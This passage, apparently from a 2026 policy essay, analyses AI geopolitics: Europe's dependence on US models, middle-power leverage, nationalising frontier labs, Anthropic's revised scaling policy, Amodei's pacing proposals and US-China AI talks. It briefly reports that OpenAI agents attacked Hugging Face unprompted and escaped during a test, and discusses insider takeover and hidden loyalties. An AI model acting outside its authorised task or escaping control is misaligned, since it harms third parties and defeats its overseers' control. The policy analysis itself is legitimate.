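The British investor Ian Hogarth anticipated some of this in his 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*, which predicted that governments would restrict foreign takeovers and support their own AI companies. He also asked whether Britain would have been better off if DeepMind had remained independent.

In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (2025, reissued May 2026), Negele, Juijn and colleagues consider it plausible that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2040, or perhaps earlier. They warn that Europe may have to choose between depending deeply on foreign AI and being marginalised economically and strategically. They argue that European governments pay too little attention to progress at the frontier, and that Europe lacks compute, investment and leading researchers. They wrote before the June order showed how suddenly a foreign government could cut off access.

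Building a competitive model at home is the most obvious and most expensive way to avoid dependence. Negele and colleagues estimate that European companies are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, the leading models could complete tasks about three to ten times as long as European models could. Europe hosts only 5 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure and pays much more for electricity than the United States. A European model could still be good enough for most offices and hospitals, and governments could inspect it and keep their data at home.

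Open-weight models are much cheaper, and measurements in 2026 mostly put the best of them four to seven months behind the frontier. A government might therefore get better AI from a free download than from a national champion, and nobody else could switch off a copy running on its own computers. But many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and a government using one in its army would have to worry about hidden behaviours. It would also need chips to run the model, and the developer might stop publishing new versions.

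A country could instead use its control of something the leaders need. The Netherlands, for example, could threaten to stop exporting ASML's chipmaking machines if Washington withheld AI. The threat would work slowly, because TSMC could keep making chips with the machines it already has. Washington could also retaliate, because ASML makes a crucial part of those machines in California. Negele and colleagues conclude that Europe's main levers give it only limited influence.

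Three middle powers, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, could together stop almost anyone from building leading AI chips. South Korea makes most of the advanced memory these chips require, and Japan supplies many of the necessary chemicals and machines. But withholding supplies would hurt their own companies first, and all three countries depend on the United States for defence. They might prefer a treaty that guaranteed access to American models, but like any promise of restraint, it would have to hold when the United States was much stronger.

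| Option | If Washington cuts off access | If an intelligence explosion puts one developer far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic model | It keeps working | It falls much further behind |
| Control of chipmaking tools | The country can retaliate | Retaliation probably comes too late |
| Alliance of middle powers | Members can share models and retaliate together | They can bargain only if they act early |
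| Treaty with the United States | Washington has broken the treaty, and the country needs a substitute | Access depends on the leader keeping its word |
| Open-weight models | Existing copies keep working | Better ones may stop appearing |

If AI improves gradually, a sensible government could buy the best American models for ordinary work and keep open-weight ones ready for essential services. That would cost far less than trying to match OpenAI. None of the options gives much protection against a sudden jump in AI capability, so countries that expect one should bargain now, while the leaders still need their chips, machines and customers.

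Negele and colleagues don't choose among these strategies. They want the president of the European Commission to order a report on preparing for AGI, modelled on Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness. Draghi's report took about a year. If the new one took as long, the length of tasks the leading models can complete could grow tenfold before it appeared.

Washington also stands to lose if other countries stop trusting American AI. Segal warns that foreign partners will adopt American AI companies' products more slowly if the government oversteps or politicises its relations with those companies. The Fable order may have kept a modest hacking ability from foreigners for 18 days while giving all of them a reason to look for another supplier.

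### One national project

One response to the fear of corporate power is to nationalise the frontier companies or merge them into a single project under government control. In 2017 Brockman thought that OpenAI should eventually become a government project, and the proposal for an AI Manhattan Project has revived the idea. A single project would end the race between American companies and could put their best safety researchers on one team with military-grade security. Voters would also have some control over the officials in charge.

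*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a 2024 essay by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson for Forethought, argues that a single project would probably do more harm than good, largely because it would concentrate power. If a president controlled both the army and the only frontier AI, no company could offer Congress or the courts an AI of similar strength.

With several companies instead of a single national project, more people could try to seize power, but others would have the means to resist. Suppose each project has a 2 percent chance of producing an attempt. With five companies, the chance of at least one attempt is almost 10 percent. If the other companies could defeat nine attempts in ten, the chance of a successful takeover would be about 1 percent. A single national project would carry the same risk if half of its attempts succeeded. Under these assumptions, keeping the companies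 separate is safer only if they can defeat more than nine attempts in ten, which they probably could not do if one of them had a very large lead.

Nationalisation would also be hard to carry out. In 1952 the US Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. The Constitution requires fair compensation for seized property, and investors value the largest AI companies at hundreds of billions of dollars each. Researchers could resign, and many are foreigners who might fail a security check.

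The US government can already get much of what nationalisation would bring. It took Fable 5 offline with a letter and won early access to Anthropic's next models without owning any of the company. Nationalisation would mainly remove a company's ability to refuse, as Anthropic did over surveillance and autonomous weapons. It would also make the government responsible for both building the AI and deciding whether it was safe.

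An international project could spread control more widely. In 1964 the United States and ten other countries set up Intelsat to run a shared satellite network. The United States held a 61 percent share at first and later accepted less than a majority. A similar arrangement for AI would let middle powers vote on decisions rather than rely on promises. But Intelsat's satellites carried telephone calls and television, so the United States could share them without giving up a chance to dominate the other members.

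## 2026: calls to slow down and talks between Washington and Beijing

An international project would take years to negotiate. In 2026, companies and governments offered smaller steps, such as delays, inspections and talks, usually on the condition that they would not fall behind a rival.

### Anthropic's conditional pause

Anthropic used to promise to stop training any model that crossed a danger threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the most careless developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told Time magazine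 that it made no sense to commit unilaterally if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. Its strictest promises apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could fully automate the work of large teams of top researchers or speed it up dramatically. The working test is whether a model could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. METR estimated that Anthropic was already improving its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests that they may be close to meeting this test, though METR may have used a different baseline.

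| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
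| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor without strong safeguards is level or close behind | Nothing about delay |

The last row is not in the policy, but it follows from the other rows and is the closest to the present situation. Models at the top of Epoch AI's index have stayed there for a median of about seven weeks, so Anthropic could seldom be sure that nobody would soon catch up. The second promise requires strong evidence about every competitor at the frontier, and a single careless competitor cancels the promise. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant, and it admits that it will often have too little information to know which situation applies.

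OpenAI's Charter promised restraint if another project was ahead, whereas Anthropic's promise of restraint applies mainly while Anthropic itself is ahead. Neither promise covers a situation in which two companies are equally advanced.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone at Anthropic who pushed for the change, says that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The essay accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, calls version 3.0 the most significant update to the policy so far. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still has an appendix on competitors. Anthropic's reasoning makes sense for a company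 that expects nobody to join its pause, but every other company can reason the same way, and no company will pause if they all do.

### What Amodei would do alone

In July, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter saying they wanted the world to be able to pace AI development, meaning slow it down when necessary. They did not ask for a slowdown to begin. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz supported them and argued that pacing would need cooperation between companies and eventually between governments, which would be too late to arrange in an emergency. OpenAI replied that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future", but did not commit to doing so.

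By September, Amodei thought it was time to slow down, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with similar aims and greater abilities could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

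Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have, so they could check whether it was following its safety rules. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, regardless of what others did. Amodei would limit the rate of progress only if other companies did too, and an agreement with China is up to governments.

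Anthropic chose to admit evaluators unilaterally, which was the step that would set it back least against its competitors. Evaluators take up some staff time and see some secrets, but a company can still train its next model about as quickly with them on site.

Amodei also warned that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. In 1969 the US government sued the country's largest car makers for conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled. AI companies would have a better motive, but they would still be agreeing to sell customers worse products than they could build.

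Amodei thought that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk, and that companies could have that time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That seems hard to achieve unless China slows down as well. A leader that slows down alone can delay its own progress by no more than the length of its lead before its follower catches up. The United States' lead is seven months by Epoch AI's average and less than three by The Cipher Brief's estimate. If American companies worked at half speed while Chinese companies kept their current pace, a seven-month lead would disappear in 14 months.

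Chinese companies learn much from American models, so they would probably slow down somewhat too. Amodei's plan for slowing down also aims to extend the lead over China. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argued that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. He backed restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation.

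Bauschard objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. To demonstrate it, Amodei would need to say which capabilities matter, how far ahead China would have to be, and for how long. Someone who thinks a three-month Chinese lead would be harmless can accept a much longer slowdown than someone who thinks it would be fatal.

### How companies and governments replied

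Altman agreed that AI companies needed to pace frontier development, but the only step he said OpenAI would match was admitting evaluators, which Anthropic had already done. Musk wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

In mid-September, ETV Bharat reported, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. A company that delays a model on its own can also end the delay as soon as a competitor gets too close. In August Zuckerberg had published an essay called *The future is for everyone* and had also urged Washington to lower the barriers to open-weight models. Such models would do more to shorten a lead than anything in Amodei's plan, though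 they would also reduce safety somewhat.

Trump rejected the slowdown and repeated that whoever wins AI wins, according to the blogger Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Chinese state media rejected it too. The nationalist tabloid Global Times wrote that Amodei's essay looked reasonable but had a hidden agenda of preserving the American lead by cutting China off from advanced hardware and know-how (Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект*, which draws on Newsweek). Amodei hid little, since he argued openly for chip controls. But the complaint is partly fair, because he was asking China to cooperate with a coalition that meant to stay ahead of it.

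Vesti.bg reports that Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, set out six main risks from AI in a journal article shortly before Amodei's essay appeared. He put the regime's security first, because hostile forces could use foreign models to spread messages that threatened it. He also listed attacks on infrastructure, the use of AI in war, and foreign limits on technology exports. A government with those fears has reason to want better AI of its own and little reason to trust an American plan for slowing down.

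Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race while calling for a slower one, and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public after two profitable quarters in a row. Amodei may be sincere, but a speed limit would still benefit whoever was ahead when it began. If every company's progress slowed by half, a competitor two months behind would need four months to reach the leader's current capability, even though the capability gap would be no larger.

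Alexandr Wang, Zuckerberg's chief AI officer, sounded much more worried than Zuckerberg did. Wang, who had helped write the proposal for deterrence by sabotage, published the essay *Superintelligence is Arriving* on 22 November. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, he found it hard to imagine people staying in control of AI a thousand times smarter than they are. He opposed handing society over to AI and wanted researchers to leave what he called the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Wang himself had asked for AI that gives people more autonomy, and Meta was still competing to build the most capable models.

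### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton* describes the accord as a voluntary agreement under which the companies would in effect police themselves.

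The accord mainly addresses accidents and negligence. An auditor might discover that a company had skipped safety tests or failed to contain its agents. But none of the reported terms would limit how far ahead a company could get if it passed its audits, or require it to share anything with competitors.

It might help a little against a takeover from inside a company. An auditor with enough access could look for the hidden loyalties that Forethought's report warns about. A board committee would be a weaker check. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes, so he can choose the directors who would oversee him.

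Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. According to his announcement, quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, its job is to keep the United States ahead of other countries in "Super Intelligence" while looking after every American's interests. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force. The other members are the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the head of the government's personnel office, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC. Republic World says they report to Trump and his chief of staff.

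Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "The risk of not being first is high", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. His appointment therefore put someone who fears losing the lead in charge of advice on managing AI's risks. Andrew Ferguson's position is also awkward, because the FTC is one of the agencies that would have to act if an American AI company shut out its competitors, and he now also works to keep American AI ahead.

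The force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. By early December, little was publicly known about its work beyond its members and tasks.

### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

Trump hosted Xi for a state visit in late September, and each government published its own account of what they had agreed. The American text, quoted in part by the satirical blog therandomarchivist in *HELLO, AMERICA*, sets up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November. In it, the two governments also promise a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. According to the American text, both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese statement calls the talks the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, and Reuters reported that Beijing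 said only that it valued Washington's use of "super intelligence".

The incident channel could be very useful if an American company's agents escaped during a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and broke into a Chinese power company. Beijing might take this for a deliberate attack, and Washington could use the channel to explain what had happened and help stop the intrusion. Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation, because a government that had attacked on purpose would also call it an accident.

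A channel of this kind does not limit what either country builds. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Both then built a great many long-range missiles before they agreed to limit them in 1972.

Before the November summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries had to balance cooperation on AI with strategic competition. Mint lists the dialogue's subjects as AI safety, risk management, model testing and human oversight of critical decisions. These are mostly ways to avoid accidents and misunderstandings, and both governments can discuss them without giving up any of their plans.

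### What Trump and Bessent said in November

In a speech to leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump called superintelligence "almost completely good", though he said that people had to manage its "bad elements" very carefully. He then said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow anything to control or stifle the technology (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*). Taken literally, this would rule out an international limit on how fast AI is developed, but not a hotline between Washington and Beijing.

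Four days earlier, the United States and nine partners had signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting sensitive technology, infrastructure and supply chains. The partners were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration is a modest version of the coalition Amodei proposed in 2024, and it could help its members stay ahead of China. But the Netherlands, home to ASML, and Taiwan, home to TSMC, did not sign it.

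Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed during their talks in China that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. An unwritten promise can still matter, because it may make a written one easier to reach later. For now, outsiders have only one side's word that the promise was made, and nobody has published a definition of "involved". The term could cover an officer who has ten seconds to approve a target chosen by a machine, even though that officer decides very little.

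Presidents Biden and Xi had reached a narrower and clearer agreement in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included this in its written summary of their meeting.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an enemy does. He expected commanders under pressure to rely on whatever the AI recommends if there are no clear rules about which decisions people must make. He also said analysts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war.

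A strict rule on human control could slightly reduce the value of an AI lead in battle, because the leader's systems would have to wait for people. But a country could still gain an advantage by using superhuman AI for slower work, such as designing better weapons, finding submarines or planning a campaign, and then having a general approve the results.

### The Qiushi article

Beijing's expectations are less clear. In November Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published an article about an "intelligence explosion", and observers disagree about how much official weight it carries. If China's leaders expected such an explosion, they would have a much stronger reason either to race or to seek a serious agreement. That expectation would also count against the view that they mainly want to put ordinary AI to use.

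An article in Qiushi does not necessarily reflect the leaders' views, because the journal publishes specialists' articles as well as Xi's speeches. In October, for example, it published the network scientist Liu Yunjie's proposal for a "high-speed rail" of computing power, a fast network to link computing centres across China. Ginger River's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power* describes the article as politically significant because it appeared in Qiushi, but presents it as a glimpse of how a leading Chinese scientist thinks.

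Liu's article also shows how a specialist might use the journal to win support for a project. He calls computing power a matter of national security and reports tests in which training a model across sites 2,000 kilometres apart was 98 percent as efficient as training it in one place. If that held for the largest models, China could combine scattered chips with little loss of efficiency, though it would still have fewer chips than the United States. The party's editors evidently thought this subject and the intelligence explosion worth discussing, but a decision by Beijing to let its companies import all the H200s they could get would be better evidence of a change in policy.

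### A speed limit on self-improvement

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would do more to limit a lead than any other proposal that year. The law would have five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The first three would mostly make accidents less likely. The speed limits would also constrain recursive self-improvement, which is how a short lead is supposed to become a decisive one.

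If a rule kept capability from doubling faster than every four months, a company that stayed four months ahead would never be more than twice as capable as its follower. The rule would stop the leader from suddenly pulling away, but it would not help the follower catch up.

Regulators would have to measure the speed of progress inside companies, and METR's estimate for Anthropic shows how imprecise such measurements are. Embedded evaluators could make the estimates more precise because they would see unreleased models. Anthropic has begun working with some embedded evaluators, and Amodei says it has taken other first steps towards following the framework voluntarily.

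Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That goes further than the company's February policy, which contains no promise to stop alone in a close race. But the remark is an aside in an essay, so it binds Anthropic even less than the policy, which the company can rewrite.

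Amodei also acknowledges a tension in Anthropic's strategy, since a company at the front has more influence on how carefully others behave but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied on 3 December that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set a good example, and so encourages others to race too. Since Amodei concedes that a company can also set an example from second place, Mowshowitz doubts that the influence is worth the extra speed. He also considers Anthropic's own safety standard badly inadequate.

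Amodei's speed limits would bind only companies under American law, unless other governments adopted them too. If they worked, they would keep one American company from pulling ahead of the others, but they would also slow the United States relative to China. Amodei would address this by maintaining export controls while seeking an agreement with Beijing. The topics Bessent has described for the dialogue do not include a limit on how fast either country may develop AI.
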